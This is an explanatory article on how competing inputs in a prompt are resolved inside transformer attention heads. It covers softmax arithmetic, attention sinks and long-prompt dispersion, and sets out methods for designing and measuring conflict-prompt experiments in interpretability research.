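# Competition between inputs in transformer attention and how to measure it in activations

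## How inputs compete inside an attention head

A transformer is a neural network that computes a prediction from a sequence, such as a passage of text or the patches of an image. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and they usually predict the next piece of text. Attention is the operation that sets transformers apart from earlier networks. It lets each position in the sequence collect information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes anew for every input.

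Prompts often contain competing inputs, which are parts that favour different outputs. For example, a report may give one date and its footnote another, or an image may show a cat above a caption about a dog. In the prompt "Anna's key is red. Anna's key is blue. The colour of Anna's key is", the words "red" and "blue" compete, and the model's next word will usually match one of them. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, try to find where in the network this outcome is determined. Attention is a natural place to start because the weights an attention head assigns across the prompt add up to a fixed total, so one input can gain weight only if others lose it.

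### From tokens to logits

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each position then has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the network updates layer by layer. Each layer (GPT-3 has 96) contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. Each block computes a result from the residual stream and adds it to the stream instead of overwriting what was there.

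*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all layers exchange information. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. So an input that loses in one layer may still be in the stream for a later layer to read.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a number called its logit. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The logit difference compares two competing answers, and here it is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". The two words are equally likely when the difference is 0, and "red" is about 2.7 times as likely as "blue" when it is 1.

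Since every block only adds to the stream, the logits can be written as a sum with one term for each component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives one term for each attention head, one for each feedforward block and one for the original embedding. Most models rescale the vector before computing the logits from it (layer normalisation), so the sum is exact only if one treats that scale as a constant. One can then measure how much a single head contributed to the difference between the logits for "red" and "blue".

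### What one head computes

An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Each head computes three kinds of vector. The query comes from the current position and represents the kind of information to retrieve. Every position the head can attend to supplies a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which carries the content to be moved. In models that generate text, a head can attend only to the current position and earlier ones.

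With $q$ for the query at the current position, $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the key and value at source position $j$, and $d$ for the number of entries in a key, the head computes

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j \, v_j W_O .$$

The first formula gives the attention score, a number that is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the number of dimensions in the vectors. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive numbers that sum to 1. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that without the division, large scores would push the softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal. The third formula averages the values using these weights, and the matrix $W_O$ converts the average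 back into the format of the residual stream.

Two parts of the head do separate jobs. The query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it writes from there. Elhage and colleagues add a qualification that matters a good deal for competing inputs. The weight of a source position depends on all the other positions, because all their scores appear in the softmax denominator. For a given weight, however, what that position adds to the output depends on its own vector alone. Within one head and one step, then, "red" can affect the contribution of "blue" only by way of the denominator. (In earlier layers the two may already have mixed, since "blue" comes later in the prompt and its position can attend to "red".)

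### The arithmetic of competition

Divide one weight by another and the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = \exp(s_i - s_j).$$

The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. If one score is 1 higher than another, its weight is always about 2.72 times as large, whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102.

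The individual weights behave differently. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_i} = a_i(1-a_i), \qquad \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -a_i a_j \quad (j \neq i).$$

Weights are positive, so the expression on the right is always negative. This means that when a rival's score goes up, every other input loses weight in proportion to the weight it already had. These losses add up to the rival's gain.

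Suppose a head gives three inputs the scores 3, 2 and 0, and then a fourth input with score 3 joins the prompt.

| Input | Score | Weight among three | Weight among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.705 | 0.414 |
| Second | 2 | 0.259 | 0.152 |
| Third | 0 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Fourth | 3 | – | 0.414 |

The first input's weight falls from 0.705 to 0.414, although its score is unchanged, because the denominator grows by a factor of 1.7. The ratio of its weight to the second input's stays at 2.72. Someone who looked only at the weights might wrongly conclude that the head now scores the first input lower. The score difference, which equals the logarithm of the weight ratio, is the better measure for comparing two particular inputs. The weights still matter because they set how much of each value the head passes on.

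The derivative also shows when attention weights are sensitive to changes in the scores. If two inputs hold half the weight each, a small rise in one score takes weight from the other at a rate of 0.25 per unit of score. If they hold 0.99 and 0.01, the rate is 0.0099, about 25 times less. A change in the prompt can therefore move a head's scores as much as those of any other head but barely change its weights, because one input was already far ahead.

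*Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida, 2026) compares this competition to divisive normalisation, a neuroscience model in which a neuron's response is its own transformed input divided by the sum of a constant and the transformed inputs of the neurons around it. Softmax has the same form, with an exponential transformation and a constant of zero. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) drew a similar analogy for layer normalisation rather than attention.

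### Longer prompts spread attention thinner

One extra input can lower the top input's weight by 0.29, and thousands of weak ones can lower it almost to zero. If one input scores 5 above all the others, which are tied, its weight is $e^5/(e^5+99)$, or 0.60, among 100 inputs, but only 0.015 among 10,000. Its weight is still 148 times that of any other input, but the other inputs together hold more than 98% of the attention. To keep its weight of 0.60 among 10,000 inputs, it would need to score about 9.6 above the others.

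Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this dilution, which they call dispersion, is unavoidable under fairly ordinary conditions. The core of the proof is short. Suppose all scores lie between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$, and write $\delta = M - m$ for the spread. The numerator of any weight is then at most $\exp(M)$, and the denominator, a sum of $n$ terms, is at least $n\exp(m)$. Hence

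$$\frac{1}{n}\exp(-\delta) \;\le\; a_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\exp(\delta).$$

With the spread fixed, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the prompt grows, including the weight of the most relevant token.

The theorem's fixed bound on scores, which holds for any prompt length, follows from the architecture. A model with a finite vocabulary starts from a finite set of token vectors. Feedforward blocks are continuous functions, so they map bounded regions to bounded regions, and attention only takes weighted averages, which stay within the same bounds. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded in every layer, and so do their products. The result needs all of these assumptions. It also requires that the head attend over the entire sequence, not just a local window, and that the softmax temperature (a number that divides the scores before the exponential, set to 1 in the formulas above)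 be above zero.

How soon dispersion sets in depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models. In Gemma 2B the spread ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads, with an average of 5.69; in Gemma 7B it ranged from 0.09 to 32.74, with an average of 5.82. The formula implies that a Gemma 2B head with the average spread could give a single token among 4,000 a weight of at most about 0.07, while a head with the widest spread could give it up to 0.998. The theorem guarantees dispersion eventually, but for some heads it would take a prompt far longer than anyone is likely to write.

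The same researchers also trained a small model with one attention head, on sets of up to 16 items, to report a property of the largest item. As the sets grew, the attention weights drifted towards uniform and accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 81.3% at 256, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Dispersion probably explains only part of this drop, because accuracy at 1,024 items rose only to 57.7% when the researchers sharpened the softmax by lowering its temperature. In large sets the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score, which sharpening cannot correct.

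One remedy is to let the scores grow with the prompt length $n$, so that they no longer have a fixed bound. Researchers disagreed about how fast they should grow. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ for scores that behave like Gaussian noise and $\log n$ for scores from a geometric model. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain that the results differ because the right factor depends on how many inputs have scores within each distance of the top score. A factor that is too small fails to separate the top competitors, and one that is too large concentrates attention on very few positions. Another remedy is to replace the softmax with a function such as α-entmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that α-entmax can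 keep a constant weight on a few high-scoring tokens at any prompt length.

Prompt length is therefore a variable to control in experiments on competing inputs. Filler text lowers the weights of both "red" and "blue" without changing their ratio if their scores stay the same, but in a real model they rarely do. Sentences inserted after the two colour words cannot change those words' keys, because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, but they do change the query at the final position and its distance from both words. The experiment needs to measure whether the ratio changes as a result.

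### Where a head puts attention it does not need

Many heads have a narrow function that isn't useful on most tokens. But the softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Trained models deal with this by putting a huge share of the attention on the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such a position an attention sink. They found it while trying to save memory by keeping the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens. With Llama-2-13B on a long book, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better) rose to 5,158 once the first tokens had dropped out of memory. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60. Line breaks carry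 no information about the book, so the position of the first tokens must matter rather than their content. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first token is the easiest place for training to settle on because every later token can attend to it.

A position can receive a lot of attention without adding much to the head's output only if its value vector is small, because the head multiplies each value by its attention weight before adding it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens. Its keys are also smaller, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so its scores are still high. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is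 an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that marks the start of the text. In the example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token the smallest, so the head's output is large when the previous token is an apostrophe and close to zero otherwise.

The sink therefore works as a volume control for the whole head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) makes this explicit. If the sink's value is approximately zero, the head's output is

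$$\text{output} \approx (1 - a_{\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde a_j \, v_j W_O ,$$

where $\tilde a_j$ is the share of input $j$ in the attention that the sink leaves over. Add a sink with score 5 to the inputs scoring 3, 2 and 0. The sink takes 0.839, and the three inputs keep 0.114, 0.042 and 0.006. Among themselves their shares are still 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the contest between them has not changed, but the head now writes its result at 16% of the previous strength.

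Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt, the start token receives almost 80% of the attention in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers who compare raw weights across prompts can easily mistake a change in this sink's weight for a change in the competition between the other inputs. Reporting the sink's weight separately, next to the shares of the remaining inputs, avoids this mistake. It also guards against overinterpreting a lopsided ratio in a head whose output is close to zero.

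Sinks arise partly because a head's attention weights must sum to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which the model must act on a trigger token and do nothing elsewhere, and proves that a one-layer softmax model can solve it only by placing nearly all attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. A model with a different attention function, whose weights need not sum to 1, solves the same task without a sink. Barbero and colleagues offer a second explanation. They argue that keeping many heads idle protects a deep network from over-mixing, the tendency of repeated averaging to make all positions alike. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the start token. This evidence is limited, because a model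 that has always had a start token may misbehave in several ways without one. The two explanations are largely compatible, since idle heads could be useful for limiting mixing and still need a sink because their weights must sum to 1. Designers can also give heads a more direct way to stay idle. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), adding a learned gate to the heads' output cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in one model.

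### Three places where an input can lose

Inputs compete first through their attention scores. If the query matches the key of "red" better than the key of "blue", the softmax gives "blue" a smaller weight, and less of its value reaches the final position.

An input can also lose at a gate, a learned multiplier that is computed from the input and scales a signal up or down. A gate that multiplies a head's entire output by one number scales "red" and "blue" equally within that head, but it can still favour one over the other if different heads mostly carry them.

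The third place is the output logits, where an input with a high attention weight can lose because of what the head writes. Suppose a head gives "red" a weight of 0.7 and "blue" a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1, the value of "red" would raise the logit of "red" by 0.5, and the value of "blue" would raise the logit of "blue" by 3. The head then adds 0.35 to the logit of "red" and 0.9 to the logit of "blue", so it pushes the answer towards the word it attends to less. More attention to a word can even lower that word's logit if the head's OV circuit largely writes the negative of what it reads. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads like this, which perhaps clear old information from the residual stream.

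Selection means that an input gains influence because a head attends to it more or a gate lets it through. Suppression means that an input loses influence because a head attends to it less, a gate scales it down, or a head writes against it in the output. The two are fairly easy to tell apart at a gate or in the logits, where one can see which signal changed and in which direction, but not in the attention weights. For example, if three inputs have scores of 3, 2 and 0, raising the first score to 4 or lowering the second to 1 widens the gap between them to 2, which makes the first input's weight 7.4 times the second's. With only those two inputs, the weights would be identical in both cases. The third input's weight distinguishes the cases, because it drops from 0.035 to 0.016 if the first score rose and increases to 0.042 if the second score fell. To claim that a head suppressed the second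 input, and did not merely select the first, one therefore needs a neutral position whose score did not change.

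## Choosing two inputs and prompts that make them compete

Before looking inside a model, a researcher needs prompts in which either of two inputs could determine the model's answer. Two contradictory sentences are often not enough. The model may be unable to produce one of the answers, or it may favour an answer only because the word is common or comes last in the prompt. The steps below use text, but they also work for conflicting instructions or an image and its caption.

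### Two answers and one conflict prompt

The researcher first picks two answers that differ at a single token. "Red" and "blue" work well because each is one token in most vocabularies, so the researcher can read both logits at the same position. "New York" and "New Delhi" work badly because both begin with the token "New". The answers are worth checking with the model's own tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), because "red" with a space before it is usually a different token from "red" without one.

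If longer answers are unavoidable, one can compare the probabilities of the complete answers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, did this with capital cities. They gave 31 language models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. The rival answer, Warsaw, isn't in the prompt, so the model has to recall it from training.

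The next step is to check that each input produces its answer when the other is absent. Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for the facts without a false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models (open research models, here up to 2.8 billion parameters) named no book authors correctly. When such a model repeats the false author from the prompt, that answer has no competitor. Capitals and official languages were a fairer test, since models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of them. Even then, it is better to check every item and drop those the model doesn't recall, because 85% recall can leave 15% of the items without a competing answer.

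The researcher then puts both inputs into one prompt and changes as little else as possible. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for changing too much. Some compared made-up passages with an unrelated set of factual ones, and others regenerated the passages, which can change the sentence structure and the position of the evidence as well as the fact.

Changing one word in a prompt can alter two things at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss a prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". If Mary gives the milk instead, the next word should be "John", but the correct name also moves from second to first in the prompt. Swapping the two names throughout makes "John" correct and keeps the correct name second. Researchers need this full swap to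 study the name separately from its position.

### Controls

Control prompts help to show what the conflict itself changes. One has only the statement about red, another has only the statement about blue, and in two more both statements give the same colour. If a model doesn't answer "red" when both statements give red, the failure comes from the task rather than the conflict.

A prompt with one statement is shorter than a prompt with two, so each token gets more attention on average. Neutral text with the same number of tokens should therefore replace the missing statement. However, text that looks neutral may still affect the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of answers that matched the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. In the smallest base model of Mistral's Ministral-3 family,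 the same share fell by 39 percentage points. A study should use at least two fillers and check whether they give the same result.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that needs no filler. Its prompts assign a variable several values in a row, and the model has to give the current one. The control renames the variable in the earlier lines, so all the values stay in place but the old ones no longer answer the question. The equivalent for Anna's key is to give the red key to Tom. If "red" still pulls the answer away from "blue", the model is probably reacting to the presence of a colour word and not to a contradiction.

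The wording of the question needs the same care, because testing only one wording can lead to the wrong conclusion about a model. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when Fouilhé and colleagues used their standard question, but it did so in 95% of cases when the prompt instead ended with a sentence starting "Of course, the capital of".

### Swapping order and roles

The effects of position and word frequency can be mistaken for the effect of an input's content. Models may favour "red" because it is the more common word. They may also favour the earlier or the later statement, and it isn't safe to assume which. With the plant-cell filler, Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement in 92.5% of cases when the filler separated it from the question, but in only 40.7% when the statement came directly before the question.

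Swapping makes these effects cancel. Suppose one statement comes from a label and the other from a note, and the researcher wants to know which source the model favours. Let $o$ be 1 if red comes first and −1 if blue does, and let $s$ be 1 if the label gives red and −1 if the note does. As a first approximation, the model's lead for "red" over "blue" is

$$\Delta(o,s) = w + p\,o + r\,s ,$$

where $w$ is a general preference for the word "red", $p$ is the advantage of coming first and $r$ is the advantage of the label. The four combinations of order and role give four values of $\Delta$. Their average is $w$. Multiplying each value by its $o$ before averaging gives $p$, and multiplying by $s$ gives $r$. Multiplying by $o \times s$ should give roughly zero, and if it doesn't, the effects do not simply add up.

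### Measuring the outcome

The lead $\Delta$ is the logit difference. It also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{red}} - \ell_{\text{blue}} = \log\frac{P(\text{red})}{P(\text{blue})} .$$

This is usually the best measure when each answer is a single token and the researcher can read the logits. It detects changes that leave the answer the same. For example, if a change to the prompt lowers $\Delta$ from 3 to 0.5, "red" still has the higher logit, but by a much smaller margin. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the logit difference between two names as its main measure of whether changing an activation worked, and argues that it reflects success better than the share of answers that flip.

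Plain probabilities can also hide components that push an answer down, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). If "blue" has a probability of 0.001 and a head lowers its logit by 2, the probability falls to about 0.0001. That is a drop of less than 0.001, while the logit difference changes by 2.

The logit difference ignores all other answers. If "red" has a probability of 0.02, "blue" 0.01 and "green" 0.9, then $\Delta$ is 0.69 in favour of "red", though the model will most likely answer "green". Researchers should report the combined probability of the two answers next to $\Delta$.

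Researchers can instead measure answer rates by letting the model write its answers, sorting them into categories and counting them. This is the only option for models whose logits are not available, and it suits long answers or models that reason before answering. Answers that match neither input need their own category, because if the share of "red" drops from 80% to 60%, "blue" may have gained 20 points, or the model may have started refusing or naming other colours. Fouilhé and colleagues scored the same models by written answers and by comparing the probabilities of the two cities. The two methods agreed closely on how often the memorised answer won (a correlation of 0.98) but less well on how often the prompt's answer won (0.73), mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, which the two-way comparison could not count.

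Offering a fixed list of answers can hide the competition too. On a set of questions about changing preferences, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time whether it wrote freely or chose from a list. But an outdated preference made up 82% of its errors in free writing and only 29% in multiple choice. (A second model judged many of the free answers, so the 82% is somewhat uncertain.)

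### When a contradiction is not a competition

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that studies of conflicts between a document and a model's training disagree because they tested different situations. Models ignored the document about 47% of the time in one earlier study and accepted it about 96% of the time in another. The paper sorts such experiments into three regimes.

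In Regime 1, the model sees a document and a question, but not its own answer. The main predictor of whether it follows the document is supposed to be the document's quality, such as how coherent it is. In Regime 2, which is the only true competition on this account, the model sees both the document and its own answer, for example because it answered the question in an earlier turn. The main predictor is then how firmly the model learned the fact. In Regime 3, the prompt specifies which source to use, and that instruction decides the outcome.

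Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a false document 99.1% of the time, but 85.1% of the time if it had already given its own answer. Telling the models which source to use had a larger effect. In a test with 100 questions, all five models followed the document every time when told to use only the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

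In Regime 2, models followed the document less often when the fact was more popular. Popularity was measured as the logarithm of Wikipedia page views for the fact's subject. Each one-unit increase in this measure lowered the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. If the logarithm is natural, as it seems to be in the paper, one unit means about 2.7 times as many views. A model that follows the document 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) would follow it about 84% to 86% of the time for a subject with 2.7 times the views. These figures apply only to the version in which the model had already given its own answer, and they exclude answers that matched neither source.

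The evidence is reasonable for this popularity effect but weak for the framework as a whole. Four of the five models show the effect regardless of how "neither" answers are counted, but in Gemini 2.5 Flash it is not statistically significant if they count as resistance. These answers made up a quarter of DeepSeek V3's responses. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. The analysis doesn't control for this, so popularity may partly reflect whether the model knew the fact at all. The study also never varied document quality, the supposed predictor in Regime 1.

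It is also a single-author preprint with some careless errors. The text gives GPT-5.5's rate of following the document on the best-known facts as 94.6%, but the table gives 71.0%. The paper cites two studies for one of the four contradictions it tries to resolve, but the reference for one study has the other's identifier, so the two may be the same paper.

Differences in the prompts could also explain the drop from 99% to 85%. In Regime 2, the prompt includes the model's earlier answer and introduces the document with the sentence "New source disagrees". Either could cause the drop without any change in how the model uses its training knowledge. The regimes are also less distinct than the paper suggests. Fouilhé and colleagues used a single statement and a question, as in Regime 1, yet 17 of their 31 models gave the memorised answer more often for frequently mentioned countries. Most of their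 models were much smaller, which may account for some of the difference.

For a study of attention, it helps if both answers appear in the prompt, because one can then measure how much attention a head gives to each. Prompts that tell the model which answer to give should be a separate condition.

### Varying the number of rivals

Some experiments vary how many inputs compete. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of text that repeatedly updated the value of each of 46 labels, such as "visual art". They then asked for the last value of every label. (They call the labels keys, but these are unrelated to the keys in attention.) They were looking for what psychologists call proactive interference, in which earlier material disrupts the recall of later material.

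As the number of values per label rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. Going from 10 values to 20 therefore lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 values, while nearly all medium-sized ones had dropped to zero. Adding an instruction to forget the earlier values barely helped.

Adding values also makes the prompt longer. Wang and Sun tried to rule out length by keeping the stream the same and varying how many labels the model had to report. Accuracy still fell as that number rose, but this test doesn't vary how many values compete for each label. Guo and colleagues' equal-length controls are more convincing. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect on prompts of the same length without overwritten values. With overwritten values, 331 of its 333 errors returned an old value of the right variable.

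Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared proactive interference with its opposite, retroactive interference, in which later material disrupts recall of earlier material. They gave 39 models identical streams and changed only the question, asking for either the first or the last value of each label.

| Values per label | Accuracy for the first value | Accuracy for the last value |
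|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

Every model did better on first values than on last ones across the whole range. People usually show the reverse pattern. The two questions are not perfectly matched, though, because the first values all come together at the start of the stream, while the last ones are scattered among other updates.

Researchers disagree about which old value replaces the right one. When there were few rivals, Wang and Sun mostly saw values from just before the last one, and Guo and colleagues also found that recent values dominated. But Chattaraj and Raj found that the wrong answers came mainly from the start of the stream. The protocols differ, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

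Both interference studies measured only behaviour, so they do not show a mechanism in attention. Chattaraj and Raj say they proposed their attention explanations after the fact and did not test them. The softmax could produce a similar curve, since every added old value takes some weight from the current one. A model could also fail because it never stored the last value properly, or because a later layer overrode the correct value. Guo and colleagues did measure attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention going to old values was 19 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 1.2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero, although both models made the same kind of error.

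### A worked design

The prompts below test whether a model favours a label or a note. Each ends with "The colour of Anna's key is".

| Variant | Statements | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Red alone | On the label, Anna's key is red. In the note, Anna's key is new. | The model cannot take "red" from the prompt |
| Blue alone | On the label, Anna's key is new. In the note, Anna's key is blue. | The model cannot take "blue" from the prompt |
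| Agreement | Both sources give red, or both give blue. | Having two colour statements confuses the model |
| No colour | On the label, Anna's key is old. In the note, Anna's key is new. | A lead for "red" that exists without any evidence |
| Conflict 1 | On the label, Anna's key is red. In the note, Anna's key is blue. | With the next three: effects of order and word |
| Conflict 2 | In the note, Anna's key is red. On the label, Anna's key is blue. | As above |
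| Conflict 3 | In the note, Anna's key is blue. On the label, Anna's key is red. | As above |
| Conflict 4 | On the label, Anna's key is blue. In the note, Anna's key is red. | As above |
| Other owner | On the label, Tom's key is red. In the note, Anna's key is blue. | Any colour word in the prompt pulls the answer |
| Longer gap | Each conflict prompt, then 30 or 120 tokens of filler, with two different fillers | The result depends on one length or one filler |
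| New wording | Each conflict prompt, ending "Anna has a key whose colour is" | The result depends on one phrasing |

The single-colour and other-owner prompts also need versions with the sources and colours swapped. The researcher should repeat the whole set with many names, objects and colour pairs, and drop pairs that fail the single-colour checks before looking at the conflict results.

Suppose the four conflict prompts give logit differences of 0.9, −1.3, 2.1 and −0.1. The preference for the word "red" is then 0.4, the advantage of coming first is −0.6 (so coming later helps), and the advantage of the label is 1.1. Someone who ran only Conflict 3 would see a difference of 2.1 and credit all of it to the label, although almost half comes from the word and its position.

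## Finding out why a head attends to one input and not the other

Suppose a model tends to answer the conflict prompts with the label's colour rather than the note's. The next step is to look at individual heads at the answer position, the last position of the prompt. How much a head attends to each word is easy to measure but harder to explain, because a score is a single number and many properties of the two words could have produced it.

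### What to record at the answer position

Useful measurements for each head are the scores of both words before the softmax, the log of the ratio of their weights, the total weight on each statement, and each word's weight times the length of its value vector. That length is best measured after applying the output matrix $W_O$, because $W_O$ can stretch or shrink the vector. The invented numbers below show how far these measures can diverge.

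| Position | Score | Weight | Length at full weight | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 6 | 0.895 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| "red" | 3 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.022 |
| "blue" | 2 | 0.016 | 2 | 0.033 |
| Each of 20 other tokens | 0 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |

The head scores "red" 1 higher than "blue", so the log-ratio of their weights is also 1. But "blue" contributes more to the head's output, because its value vector is four times as long. The start token receives 89% of the attention but contributes less than either colour.

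A single score can only be interpreted relative to the others. The log-ratio of two words' attention weights doesn't depend on the attention sink, but it doesn't show how much attention the two words get together. For example, a head with weights of 0.0003 and 0.0001 has a log-ratio of 1.1 but hardly attends to either word.

Raw weights are especially hard to compare between models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes two GPT-2 models that differ only in their softmax. The first token received 46% of all attention in the model with the ordinary softmax, and 4% in the model that adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that the weights can sum to less than 1. The same log-ratio between "red" and "blue" would correspond to very different weights in these two models.

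The total weight on a statement depends on its length. If one statement has twelve tokens, the other has six, and all of them have the same score, the longer statement gets twice the weight. Dividing by the number of tokens fixes this case but creates the opposite error when a head attends only to the colour word, because the longer statement then appears to get half as much attention. Using statements of equal length is best. Where that is impossible, one can report the total and the largest single weight in each statement.

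It also matters which tokens are counted as part of a statement, because earlier layers may have copied its content to another token. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on a text about a trip to Zambia. The head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", to which an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Measuring attention only to the words that refer to Zambia would have missed this.

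Weight multiplied by length shows how much a head writes from a position, but not what it writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* gives the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes the name "Yuki", which is the answer to the question. A large product for "red" therefore doesn't show that the head raises the logit of "red".

### The dispute over weights as explanations

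Researchers have debated how much attention weights explain since before large language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with one attention layer near the output. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

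Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably match a gradient-based measure of importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost the same. In one negative review, the network attended to "waste". With an alternative set of weights that favoured "was", the output was still 0.01, which means clearly negative.

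In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that weights can be one valid explanation without being the only one. And some of the tasks didn't need attention. On one set of news articles, a network scored 0.960 on F1 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) when forced to weight all words equally and 0.964 with learned weights, so changing the weights could hardly have mattered there.

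Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. To test whether these alternative weights were as informative as the originals, they used each set in a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. But on medical notes about anaemia, it scored 0.931 with the original weights and 0.932 with the alternative ones. Their reply weakens the original claim but does not refute it for every task.

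Because different attention weights can give the same output, *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. This only partly settles whether a set of measurements has a unique explanation. Other researchers turned to experiments that remove or change whole heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this history in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, but that testing those hypotheses requires interventions.

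That seems right for competing inputs as well. A weight correctly describes how much one head reads from "red", but a transformer has hundreds of heads, and the model's answer may not depend on this one. Neither side of the dispute tried to explain why the attention layer had computed those weights, either.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced QK attribution, a way to explain attention scores using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few of them for each vector. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a label such as "correct answer" is an interpretation.

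The method first writes the residual stream at the query position $q$ and at the key position $k$ as a sum of features:

$$x_q = \sum_i f_i\, u_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j g_j\, u_j + b + e_k .$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, $b$ is a constant vector (the bias), and $e_q$ and $e_k$ are the errors, the parts the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

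The attention score is the product of these two vectors with a matrix $W_{QK}$ between them, which combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying out the sums gives

$$s = \frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt d} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, \frac{u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j}{\sqrt d} \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e .$$

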